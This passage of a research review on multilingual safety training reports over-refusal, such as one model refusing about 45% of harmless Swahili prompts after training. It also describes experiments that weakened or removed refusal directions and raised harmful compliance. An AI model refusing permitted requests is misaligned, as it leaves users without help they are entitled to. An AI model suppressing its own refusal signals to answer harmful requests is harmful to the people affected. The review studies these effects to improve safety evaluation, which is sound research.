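| Yoruba | 61.5 | – | 0.085 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |

In this model, the separation score follows the compliance rate fairly closely. Belarusian behaves like a weaker version of English, in that its direction aligns with the English one and strengthening the English signal nearly eliminates harmful answers. In Bashkir and Tajik, the same intervention removes only about half of the harmful answers.

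Ivanova also tested how much refusals in one language depend on a direction computed from another. Interfering with the Belarusian direction raised compliance in English from 4.9% to 93%, so refusals in the two languages rely on a common signal. With the Bashkir direction, English compliance was only 5.9%. Compliance in Bashkir fell from 88% to 72%, when it should have risen if the direction carried the model's refusals. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages don't reliably affect refusals in any language tested.

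That conclusion is slightly too strong for Tajik. Interfering with the Tajik direction raised compliance from about 25% to 72% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33% in English, changes much too large to be sampling noise. It seems to contain some of the shared signal, mixed with much else.

The result may be partly circular. The method looks for the activity that goes with refusing, but this model refuses only about one harmful request in ten in Bashkir and Tajik, so there may be very little of that activity to find. A failed direction in Bashkir therefore shows that the model rarely refuses in that language now, which the compliance rate had already shown. It is weaker evidence of how readily the model could learn to refuse.

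The signal may also be in different layers for different languages. Ivanova measured it at layer 30, which works for English and Belarusian. At that layer, the Bashkir direction is almost unrelated to the English one, but the two are most similar around layers 35 to 40. The Tajik direction is most similar to the English one around layers 20 to 25.

These results suggest that the number of safety examples needed varies by language. Belarusian examples would mostly adjust an existing connection, so k should be small. Bashkir and Tajik examples would first have to teach the model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which probably means a larger k and possibly a higher floor. The 41% and 43% that remain after strengthening the English signal aren't floors for training, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights and that intervention doesn't.

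The study covers one model and uses prompts translated by Google's translation service. Ivanova used knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian to check the translations, and was least confident about Bashkir. The effects of a language's resources and its relatedness to other languages are also hard to separate. Belarusian has the same rating as Thai on a common 0-to-5 scale of language resources, but the model can also apply what it learned from Russian to Belarusian. Either its resources or its similarity to Russian could explain the better results in Belarusian.

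### A tenth of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, came to a more pessimistic view from four African languages: Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected machine translations of an English set of harmful questions, then wrote a second version of each that fits local life. The researchers computed an English direction and one for each African language, and measured how much of the English signal the other language retains:

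retained share = (r_English · r_other) / (r_English · r_English)

The dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way. A share of 100% means harmful prompts in the other language move the activations as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A share of 0% means they don't move the activations along that direction at all, and a negative share means they move them slightly the opposite way. The table gives the shares at layer 16 for the corrected translations.

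| Language | Mistral (%) | Llama (%) | Qwen2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |

Eleven of the twelve shares are below 10%. The exception is Swahili in Llama. Native speakers who read the models' answers also found that Llama refused comparatively well in Swahili.

A share equals the cosine of the angle between the two directions multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, so either factor can make it low. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine is 0.46 and the Swahili direction is about 0.59 times as long as the English one, which gives 27%. For Twi in Qwen2.5, the length ratio is about the same, at 0.60, but the cosine is only 0.14, so the share is lower because the Twi direction is less aligned with the English one.

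The directions for the localised questions were almost identical to those for the plain translations, with cosines of at least 0.95, so unfamiliar cultural references aren't the main reason for the weak link to English.

If so little of the English signal reaches these languages, English examples should transfer poorly and the starting rate should stay high. Examples in the language itself would then have to create the link to that signal, which suggests a large k. This doesn't imply a high floor, because the measurements describe models before any training in these languages, and a few hundred examples might supply the missing link.

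Oppong and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational, and their check on behaviour is weak. The models gave stock refusal phrases an average probability of about 1%, but that isn't a refusal rate, because a model can refuse in many other words. They also warn that these models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety.

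### A weak signal can still sort requests

These findings seem to conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues, who found that a direction computed from high-resource languages separates harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones, including Amharic and Swahili. The probability that a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one was above 85% in most languages and, in the worst case, still well above the 50% expected by chance.

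Both can be true to an extent, because the studies measured different things. The retained share measures the size of the average shift, while the sorting test checks only whether harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. If harmless Swahili prompts all score between 0 and 1 and harmful ones between 1 and 2, the sorting is perfect, even if harmful English prompts score 20. Aziz and colleagues did find that harmful prompts score lower in low-resource languages, so a threshold that suits English misses them.

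Negative shares are harder to reconcile, since they mean harmful prompts fall on the wrong side on average. The details of the method probably matter here. Aziz and colleagues computed their direction from ten languages pooled together and chose the layer in each model where it affected refusals most, layer 10 for Llama. Oppong and colleagues used English alone and reported layer 16. The shifted peaks for Bashkir and Tajik show that measuring at a fixed layer can miss a signal. But the choice of layer can't explain the disagreement over Qwen2.5, where the two studies measured at layers 15 and 16, so the pooled direction or the different prompts may be responsible.

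If the threshold is the main problem, very few examples could be enough to fix it. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to improve how well harmful requests were separated from harmless ones. Turning that better separation into refusals was harder. With 32 examples of each type, Aziz and colleagues' method raised the average refusal rate on harmful requests in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, so about a third still weren't refused.

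The remaining failures differed by model. In Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the method had sorted as harmless, which better calibration might catch. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the method had sorted correctly and strengthened the signal for, but the model still didn't refuse. More sorting examples would not fix these. Llama's failures were split about evenly between the two types. If fine-tuning had the same problems, Gemma's harmful compliance would keep falling with more examples, while Qwen's might level off unless training also strengthened the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it.

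### Predictions against trained models

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on different numbers of safety examples, so their implications for the curve remain predictions. The MSafeTemp results include some of the same languages and allow a rough check of those predictions.

Belarusian, which shares the English signal, did well without safety examples of its own. Neuwinger and colleagues found that harmful compliance in Belarusian fell from between 9.4% and 13.5% before training to between 1.9% and 2.0% after it, across all three models.

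Safety training in other languages reduces harmful compliance in Hausa more than internal measurements would suggest. Oppong and colleagues found essentially none of the English signal in Hausa in their Llama model. Yet when Neuwinger and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in 44 other languages, compliance in Hausa fell by more than half. Perhaps training in many languages builds a signal that carries over to more languages than the English one does, or perhaps training can transfer even to a language that retains almost none of the English signal. Either way, a weak English signal in a language before training is poor evidence that harmful compliance will level off at a high rate there.

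The remaining gaps still suggest that some languages need at least some safety examples of their own. *Who Bridges Safety?* found that safety data in high-resource languages contains useful knowledge, but that this knowledge doesn't carry over reliably unless training also includes examples in the other languages. This is consistent with the result for Zulu in Apertus, which had no examples and hardly improved.

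Training may also reach a limit in language quality rather than in refusals. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) describes models trained on a new set of Hausa preference data and concludes that the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones transfers more easily than the command of Hausa needed to act on it. Adding noisier examples eased the trade-off between safety and language quality in SFT but changed little in DPO. A developer who tracked only harmful compliance might see it fall to a low floor while users got refusals in poor Hausa.

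Harmful compliance is most likely to level off at a high rate in languages such as Bashkir, Tajik and Twi, where the shared signal is faint and the models were trained on little text. MSafeTemp includes none of the three. Training on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples in Tajik would be a better way to learn about that rate than measuring the language's refusal direction again.

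## What counts as one example

Training on 100, 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples in Tajik would give a useful curve only if it were clear what counts as one example. Researchers usually count rows of training data. But translating, rewording or copying one harmful request can turn it into many rows, and the model may train on each row several times. Two languages with the same number of rows can therefore get quite different amounts of safety training.

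### From 2,000 requests to 200,000 rows

MSafeTemp, the dataset behind the training runs in 44 languages, shows how much these counts can differ. Neuwinger and colleagues built its training part from 2,000 harmful English requests. For each request, they made three templates per language (the translated original and two paraphrases) and filled the gaps in each template in up to five ways. One request can therefore become 15 rows in a language, so the training part can have up to 30,000 rows per language and 1.32 million in total.

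The training mixture for Apertus used only some of these. Its 207,792 refusals average about 4,700 per language. If they all come from the 2,000 original requests, each request appears on average more than twice in every language and about 104 times overall. The number of examples in Swahili could therefore reasonably be given as 4,700, counting every refusal, or 2,000, counting only distinct requests.

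The versions of a request can differ in content as well as wording, so a question about one illegal substance may become a question about another. About 70% of the harmful terms that fill the gaps are distinct. However, Neuwinger and colleagues found that further paraphrases and fillings added less and less diversity and quality. A new version probably teaches the model more than a copy but less than a new request would, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

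This uncertainty also affects the saturation point. The invented language A came within 2 points of its floor after about 500 examples. Suppose those were 500 different requests and extra versions of a request taught the model nothing. A researcher who made 15 versions of each request would then report a saturation point of 7,500 rows for the same language and model.

Repeated passes also increase the count. Krasnodębska and colleagues went through their data three times, so 2,889 Latvian pairs meant 8,667 training steps, if each step used one pair. Repetition has some effect. In the Japanese experiment, 16 copies of 762 examples worked better than one copy of 1,464, and in English a single refusal repeated ten times was enough to repair damaged models.

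Some rows may also not be safety examples. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers checked a sample of MSafeTemp and agreed with 91% of its "harmful" labels. If the training rows are similar, about 400 of the 4,700 in each language contain no clearly harmful request.

### When 2,800 examples per language did harm

Training on many safety examples can even make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used knowledge distillation to try to pass a strong model's refusals on to weaker ones. They sent 28,190 prompts from XSafety, a multilingual safety test, to OpenAI's o1-mini, then fine-tuned three smaller models on its answers in two passes.

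XSafety has about 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, so the number of examples per language was almost the same as in RefusEU. The smaller models had already received safety training. The table gives the share of MultiJail requests that they answered harmfully.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training on all answers (%) | After training on simple refusals only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
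| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |

Gemma's rate rose by 16.6 points. It rose from 2.9% to 16.9% in high-resource languages and from 7.2% to 25.3% in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Repeated runs confirmed the increases for Gemma and Qwen, but Llama's small increase could be due to chance. Three larger models also became less safe, by 1 to 8 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the problem to ambiguous answers. Many of o1-mini's replies carefully discussed topics close to harmful material, such as controversial history or an unsafe role-play, instead of refusing. A judge model classified 33.1% of the answers as this kind and 57.2% as simple refusals. An ambiguous answer may be harmless in itself, but it shows the smaller model how to engage with a request it would otherwise have declined.

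All three models did better when trained only on the simple refusals, with at most about 1,900 rows per language instead of 2,800. Qwen and Llama became safer than they had been at the start. Gemma still became less safe, but the decline was less than half as large as with 2,800 rows.

The filtered runs were also shorter, which might have protected the models' earlier safety training. A run with the same number of randomly chosen answers would have tested this, but the researchers don't report one. In Llama and Qwen, scores on school mathematics fell about as much with the filtered data as with the full set, so the shorter training seems to have disturbed those models just as much. This makes it more likely that the content of the removed answers mattered.

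The requests themselves were probably not the problem. Qin and colleagues also took their training requests from XSafety, in four of its languages, but had GPT-4o write the answers. SFT on those answers lowered the average failure rate on MultiJail from 21.2% to 8.5% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 21.7% to 17.1% in Qwen-3-8B. The two experiments differ in other ways; for example, Qin and colleagues count unusable answers as failures.

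In a more controlled comparison, Qin and colleagues kept the requests and the number of examples the same and changed only the model that wrote the training answers. After SFT, Qwen-3-8B failed on 19.0% of the PKU-SafeRLHF test when the answers came from GPT-4o and on 21.5% when they came from Qwen3-32B, an open model.

### The Hindi result is about general alignment

*Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (Paul, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) reports the result on 40,000 filtered Hindi examples, which is often relevant to this argument about quality and quantity. Lemofouet and colleagues include the result in their review of safety research, but it concerns general alignment. Paul, Kamath and colleagues compared their models on conversation, instruction following and mathematics, and only about 5% of their training data was unsafe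 material.

Llama-3.1-405B translated about 200,000 English training examples into Hindi, with instructions to leave code, formulas and web addresses unchanged. A second model then scored each translation on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format. Only examples with full marks on all five were kept, and a further check removed answers that no longer fitted their questions. About half the data remained after this filtering.

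The review describes the 40,000 examples as preference data, but the experiment that varied the amount used ordinary SFT examples. Paul and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Hindi model on 20,000 to 100,000 filtered examples and compared it with one trained on the unfiltered 200,000. Every run also included the same 200,000 English examples, so the results don't show the effect of Hindi data alone, which the researchers tested in a separate experiment.

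If the 5% share stayed the same after filtering, the 40,000 examples would include about 2,000 safety examples, and the unfiltered set would include about 10,000. Equal scores on mathematics or conversation can't show whether those two amounts made the model equally likely to refuse. The researchers also translated the safety examples differently from the rest. Llama often refused to translate harmful text, so they used Google's translation service for all of it.

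### Matching the English reward gap

The training method also affects how much a model learns from each example. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that uses the model's own behaviour in English as the target for other languages. The training data came from only 100 harmful requests, each with a safe and a harmful answer. Translating these into six languages gave 700 pairs, including the English ones.

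The method starts from a quantity called the reward gap, which measures how strongly the model prefers the safe answer:

gap = (log P(safe answer) ÷ length of safe answer) − (log P(harmful answer) ÷ length of harmful answer)

P is the probability the model assigns to an answer after reading the request. Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer than refusals. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. Since these are natural logarithms, in English a typical word of the safe answer was about 4.9 times as probable as a typical word of the harmful one, but in Swahili it was only 1.05 times as probable.

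Training then proceeds in three steps. The original model, whose weights stay fixed, supplies the English gap for a request. The model in training computes its own gap for the translated request. The training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

loss = (β × gap in target language − gap in English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

Here β is a scaling constant, set to 1 for Llama. In the second term, h stands for the model's internal activations at the end of the English request, and h₀ for the same activations in the original model. The first term pulls the Swahili gap towards the English one, and the second discourages changes to how the model processes English. DPO has no such target and keeps rewarding a wider gap.

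The table shows Llama's results on MultiJail. Both methods used the same 700 training pairs. Zhao and colleagues counted both harmful and irrelevant answers as failures.

| Language | Reward gap before training | Failures before training (%) | After DPO (%) | After MPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 20.3 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 16.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
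| Korean | 0.29 | 52.4 | 15.9 | 4.8 |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 49.5 | 22.9 | 12.4 |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 10.8 |

Llama's rate of harmful compliance in Swahili was about 37% with DPO and 10.8% with MPO, using the same 100 examples. From the DPO result alone, one might have concluded that the rate had reached a floor or that Llama needed far more examples. A rate that stops falling may therefore reflect the training method as much as the language.

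Zhao and colleagues also trained Llama on 100, 200, 300 and 400 pairs per language. MPO's average failure rate stayed fairly stable, while some of the other methods did worse with the larger sets. With MPO, 100 pairs per language apparently gave most of the benefit, although Llama had already had safety training and one language could still have been improving while the average stayed stable.

Translation errors also did less damage with MPO. When Llama translated the training pairs itself, a variant of DPO left failure rates of 80% in Bengali and 81% in Swahili, far worse than before training. With data from the same source, MPO left 9% and 11%. MPO also gave the best results with each of three sizes of a dedicated translation model, while the other methods' results varied considerably.

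Zhao and colleagues' claim that each request needs its own English target is less certain. When they replaced the individual targets with a constant gap of 1.58, the average failure rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.0% for MPO, and general helpfulness was only slightly lower. The size of the target may matter more than tailoring it to each request.

MPO's effectiveness also depends on the model's proficiency in the language. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it lowered the Bengali rate from 73.0% to 53.7%, but the Swahili rate only from 98.1% to 92.4%. Qwen often wrote irrelevant text in both languages, and training on 100 refusals can't make a model proficient in Swahili.

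### Self-distillation without written answers

Qin and colleagues went further and removed the written answers. In their method, multilingual self-distillation, one model acts as both teacher and student, and the difference lies in what each copy reads. For a harmful request in Bengali, the main version works as follows:

1. The student reads only the Bengali request and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the Bengali request, its English version, and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali.
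3. At each word of the student's answer, both copies give probabilities for what should come next.
4. Training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The teacher's weights stay fixed.

Each word is weighted by the teacher's certainty multiplied by one minus the probability that the student gives to the teacher's first choice. The weight is highest where the teacher's certainty is high and the student gives that choice a low probability. This tends to happen where an answer turns towards refusal or compliance.

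The next table gives failure rates on MultiJail for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with MPO for comparison. Qin and colleagues trained MPO on XSafety requests with answers from GPT-4o, so the table also shows how MPO performs when a different group uses it with more data.

| Language | In the training data | Before training (%) | MPO (%) | Self-distillation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
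| Chinese | Yes | 10.8 | 10.8 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | Yes | 11.4 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Bengali | Yes | 14.0 | 22.2 | 2.2 |
| Italian | No | 22.5 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| Vietnamese | No | 13.7 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Korean | No | 17.5 | 6.0 | 1.3 |
| Thai | No | 10.8 | 14.9 | 1.9 |
| Swahili | No | 69.5 | 14.9 | 4.1 |
| Javanese | No | 39.4 | 22.2 | 5.1 |

Self-distillation reduced the failure rate to about 5% or less in every language, including six with no training requests. MPO performed much worse here than in its authors' own test, and results in Bengali got worse. SFT had also reduced Llama's failures in most languages, but it sharply lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. With self-distillation, that score stayed at 48%.

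Longer training doesn't explain self-distillation's advantage. When Qin and colleagues gave each method 30 minutes on one processor, Llama's average failure rate was 12.3% with SFT, 11.1% with DPO and 2.7% with self-distillation.

For the method to work, the model must already refuse reliably in English. The English and Bengali versions of each request must also match, because a bad translation gives the teacher and student different questions. The method can't supply missing language skills, as Qwen-3-8B's unusable Swahili answers showed.

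Examples are hard to count in self-distillation. A safety example pairs a request with an answer, but this training set contains only requests, so by that definition it has no examples, even in Bengali. The student model generates the answers during training, and could generate a different one each time the same request appears. The number of requests is the only count that can be compared with other studies.

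### Examples that include reasoning

The teacher's English reasoning contributed a good deal to these results. When the teacher was given the English request without an instruction to reason, the average failure rate was 7.0% instead of 2.0% for Llama and 15.6% instead of 10.0% for Qwen-3-8B.

A written example can also include reasoning, as in STAR-1, the English set of about 1,000. In a 2026 student project, *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, Al Sahili translated STAR-1 and used it to train a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. The test covered English, Thai, Spanish, French and Hindi. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, the average share of unsafe answers was 62.6% before training and 34.0% after training on the English examples. It was 19.5% after training on translated requests with English reasoning, and 17.4% when the reasoning was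 translated too.

Most of the improvement over English-only training came from translating the requests, although Al Sahili emphasises the translated reasoning. Translating the reasoning as well added 2 points, which is a small difference for one model and one automated judge. On a second test, it added only 1 point.

Al Sahili doesn't state whether the multilingual sets had 1,000 rows in total or 1,000 in each language. If each language had 1,000, the model would have been trained on five times as many rows as in the English run, and some of the gain might come from longer training.

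Work on guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe instead of answering users, also suggests that reasoning makes examples more valuable. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a guard model, ConsistentGuard, that learned from 1,000 examples with reasoning and outperformed larger classifiers. But classifying a request is easier than refusing it in fluent Hausa, so 1,000 may not be the right figure for models that answer users.

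### Translated and local requests

A translated request reflects the concerns of its original author, often an American. Someone in Nigeria may ask about different groups, drugs or frauds, and training on translations might not prepare a model for those requests.

The evidence from training again comes mostly from guard models. Lemofouet and colleagues describe CultureGuard, which was trained on 386,000 culturally adapted examples in nine languages and did better on non-English tests than models trained on translated English data. Adding naively translated examples to the training data for LionGuard 2, a moderation system for Singapore, made it worse.

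To train models that answer users, Aakanksha and colleagues built their data from native speakers' prompts. Harmful compliance then fell further on native speakers' test prompts than on translated ones in Hindi, but less in French. The French result is unexpected because the training data should have helped most on test prompts of the same kind.

Requests with local references aren't necessarily harder to refuse, either. Neuwinger and colleagues tested eight open models on translated HarmBench requests and on versions with local references. Seven of the eight gave harmful answers to the local versions less often. Apertus-70B did so for 6.0% of the local versions, compared with 13.0% of the translations. Only Apertus-8B did worse, at 12.2% compared with 10.1%. A language model wrote the local versions using notes on each culture, so requests from real users might give a different result.

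None of these experiments trained the same model on equal numbers of translated and locally written requests, so we can't yet assume that 500 translated examples are worth as much as 500 locally written ones, or that they are worth less.

### Units for a comparable dose

The number of different harmful requests in each language is the most useful figure for comparing doses. Studies should also report the number of rows and training passes, because repetition has an effect too. They should state whether the same requests appear in other languages, since 44 translations of a request give a model far more exposure to its content than the count for one language suggests.

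| Training data | Different requests | Rows per language | Rows in all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSafeTemp, for Apertus | at most 2,000 | about 4,700 | 207,792 |
| RefusEU, balanced | up to 34,668 | 2,889 | 34,668 |
| XSafety, for distillation | about 2,800 | about 2,800 | 28,190 |
| MPO, main experiment | 100 | 100 | 700 |
| Japanese data, 16 copies | 762 | 12,192 | 12,192 |

The Japanese run has the most rows per language, followed by MSafeTemp. But RefusEU has by far the most distinct requests, because language models wrote its questions separately in each language.

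To predict the harm in the distillation experiment, a reader would have needed complete counts and also to know who wrote the answers, what share of them were clear refusals, and whether anyone filtered them. For translated data, studies should name the translation system and report how many rows a speaker of the language checked. "2,800 examples in Bengali" would then become "2,800 requests shared with nine other languages, in two passes, with answers from o1-mini, about a third of which were ambiguous."

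## Over-refusal, misunderstood prompts and errors in scoring

Researchers need a reliable measure of harmful compliance as well as an accurate count of safety examples. The harmful-compliance rate can fall or level off for reasons that have little to do with the model learning to refuse harmful requests.

### Refusing harmless requests too

A model that refuses everything gives no harmful answers, so Neuwinger and colleagues also tested for over-refusal. They made harmless versions of their harmful test prompts by filling the same templates with innocent words. For instance, a question about making an illegal drug might become one about making soap. The table shows the share of these harmless prompts that each model refused before the MSafeTemp training, after SFT and after DPO.

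| Model | English (%) | Average of other languages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 20.8 → 10.2 → 6.2 | 10.3 → 13.4 → 6.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 → 6.4 → 5.8 | 4.5 → 14.1 → 5.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 10.3 → 10.3 → 10.1 | 2.7 → 28.4 → 19.8 |

Olmo's over-refusal did not change in English, but it rose tenfold in other languages after SFT, and DPO reversed only about a third of that increase. Llama's over-refusal ended near its starting level. DPO probably helps because most of its pairs train the model to answer. In 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, the preferred response is a helpful answer to a harmless request and the rejected one is a refusal.

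Over two stages of training, Olmo's harmful compliance in Swahili fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, which appeared to be one of its best results, but over-refusal rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Blanket refusal can't explain the whole improvement, because refusing 45% of all Swahili requests at random would have reduced harmful compliance only to about 11%. Olmo did learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it would now refuse a Swahili speaker's innocent question about a sensitive subject almost half the time.

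Over-refusal doesn't closely follow a language's resource level. In Olmo it reached 44% in Estonian and 39% in Hungarian, but only 10% in Yoruba. It can also transfer to languages with no examples in the training data, as in Belarusian, where the rate rose from 8.8% to 36.1%.

Apertus reached a low harmful-compliance rate of 1.2% in Yoruba, but its over-refusal rate there rose from 0% to 27.3%. Like Olmo's harmful-compliance rate in Amharic, the 27.3% may be based on very few answers, since 3 refusals out of 11 would give the same percentage. Llama's average is good, but its over-refusal rate also rose from 0% to about 15% in both Yoruba and Irish.

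Some of these refusals may have been correct. The speakers who checked MSafeTemp's labels agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because a softened or fictional request still seemed harmful to them. But mislabelled prompts can't explain all of the over-refusal, because the two German raters agreed with 79 of the 80 labels they judged, and Olmo's over-refusal in German still rose from 5.3% to 14.6%.

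The refusals were also often partial. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a second judge count only full refusals by Apertus and Llama, most of the over-refusal after SFT disappeared. Their figures compare stages of training, not different numbers of safety examples, so they don't show how many examples it takes before over-refusal becomes a problem in a given language.

### Misunderstood requests

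A low harmful-compliance rate can also come from irrelevant answers. *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test in seven African languages, counts these "deflected" answers separately from harmful answers and refusals.

GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 39.9% of requests in English and 38.1% in African languages. However, it refused 56.3% of the English requests and only 17.8% of those in African languages, while deflected answers rose from 3.8% to 44.1%. The harmful compliance rate alone doesn't reflect this difference. Many of the deflected answers might become harmful if a user reworded the request or a developer improved the model's command of the language.

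Better comprehension may have increased harmful compliance between two versions of Grok, xAI's model. On Amharic prompts about local subjects, deflected answers fell from about 50% in Grok-3 to 27% in Grok-4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. Safety training could also improve comprehension, as it may have done for Olmo in Amharic. In an experiment that varies the number of safety examples, adding more may therefore improve both comprehension, which raises harmful compliance, and refusal, which lowers it.

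Harmless test prompts also help identify misunderstanding, because a model that can no longer handle a language will fail on those too. Aziz and colleagues scored harmless and harmful prompts separately for this reason. The models they tested still answered harmless requests in low-resource languages, so their failure to refuse harmful ones wasn't just a general inability to handle those languages.

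### When harmless training lowers the curve

Fine-tuning can also damage a model's abilities. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, trained six small safety-tuned models on 1,000 harmless instructions with answers. They made a version of the data in each of nine languages, trained a separate model on each, and repeated every training run three times. They then tested the models on 440 harmful prompts, both in English and in the training language.

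The table gives harmful compliance in the training language for the smallest model of each family. The lighter and stronger settings differ in how heavily the newly trained weights count.

| Model | Language | Before training (%) | Lighter setting (%) | Stronger setting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | Portuguese | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Hindi | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Portuguese | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
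| Llama-3.2-1B | Hindi | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Portuguese | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Hindi | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

Qwen's harmful compliance in Hindi fell from 42.3% to 4.8% after training on 1,000 examples, none of which were safety examples. If they had been refusals, the safety training would have looked very successful. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that the model was collapsing, because it also complied less often with harmless English requests. Its score on a short multiple-choice knowledge test didn't fall, so such a test can miss the problem.

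More training made this worse. Harmful compliance in the training language fell further in many models after three passes through the data instead of one, and it was often zero after five. Hawkins and colleagues attribute these drops, too, to lost capability. A plot of harmful compliance against the amount of training would show a smooth fall to zero but not its cause.

In Gemma, by contrast, training on harmless Portuguese data more than tripled harmful compliance in the 1-billion-parameter model and raised it fourfold in the 4-billion-parameter model. Part of the increase may reflect the models' improved Portuguese, since they usually started with lower rates of harmful compliance in other languages than in English.

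### A control arm in the same language

A dose experiment needs a control arm. For every model trained on some number of safety examples in a language, researchers would train another on the same number of harmless examples in that language, with ordinary helpful answers. The rest of the data, the length of the examples and the number of training steps should match. The effect of the safety examples at each dose is the difference between the two models, rather than the change in one model from before to after safety training.

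The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose training on 1,000 Hindi refusals had reduced Qwen3-0.6B's harmful compliance rate to 4%. That would be 38 points lower than before training, but less than 1 point lower than in a control model trained on harmless Hindi data. If training on 1,000 Portuguese refusals had left Gemma-3-1B at 15%, its rate would be less than 3 points lower than before training but 45 points lower than in its control.

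Using harmless English examples as the control for Hindi refusals would overstate the refusals' effect, because Hindi text has an effect by itself. Tested in English, Qwen3-0.6B complied with 69.8% of harmful requests after training on harmless English data and with 36.5% after training on the Hindi version of the same data.

Deng and colleagues included a run on harmless pairs alone, but the two large 2026 experiments, on RefusEU and MSafeTemp, report no such run. The final models in those two experiments still answered most harmless requests, or at least scored reasonably on general tests, so a collapse as large as Qwen3-0.6B's is unlikely in most languages. A smaller loss in one or two low-resource languages would be easy to miss.

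### Judges that err more in some languages

Language models score most of these tests, and they make two kinds of mistake. If a judge catches a share s of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of the safe ones, then

measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

Suppose training has eliminated harmful answers in both English and Yoruba, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe English answers and 6% of safe Yoruba ones. The measured curves would level off at 1% and 6%, and Yoruba would seem to have a higher floor. Missed harmful answers lower the measured rate. If the judge catches 90% of harmful answers in English but only 60% in Amharic, and flags no safe ones, a true rate of 20% in both languages would be measured as 18% in English and 12% in Amharic.

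Such differences between languages are realistic. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label 1,500 answers in six African languages. GPT-4.1, their main judge, agreed with the majority of the speakers on 79.8% of the Swahili answers, 69.5% of the Hausa and 57.0% of the Amharic. Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5 did somewhat better in Amharic, at 62.6% and 60.1%, but worse in Swahili. Amharic has its own script, which may be harder for the judges than the Latin alphabet used by the other five languages.

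In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of requests for misinformation, automated judges usually matched human labels more than 85% of the time, but were less accurate and less consistent in Igbo. However, the amount of data available in a language doesn't reliably predict how well judges will do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes a joint test by government institutes in which judges diverged from human experts most in Japanese and Telugu. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review, lists several studies that can't reveal such differences because they report only a single figure for all languages combined.

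Translating the answers into English before scoring is another source of error. When Hawkins and colleagues did this, reviewers found 99% of the translations from Hindi accurate but only 74% of those from Irish and Tagalog.

Raw agreement can also flatter a judge. If 97% of answers are safe, two judges who call everything safe except for a few random answers will agree nearly all the time. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found this pattern where one label dominated. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

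kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety test in South Asian languages, kappa between GPT-4o and human annotators averaged 0.63 across languages.

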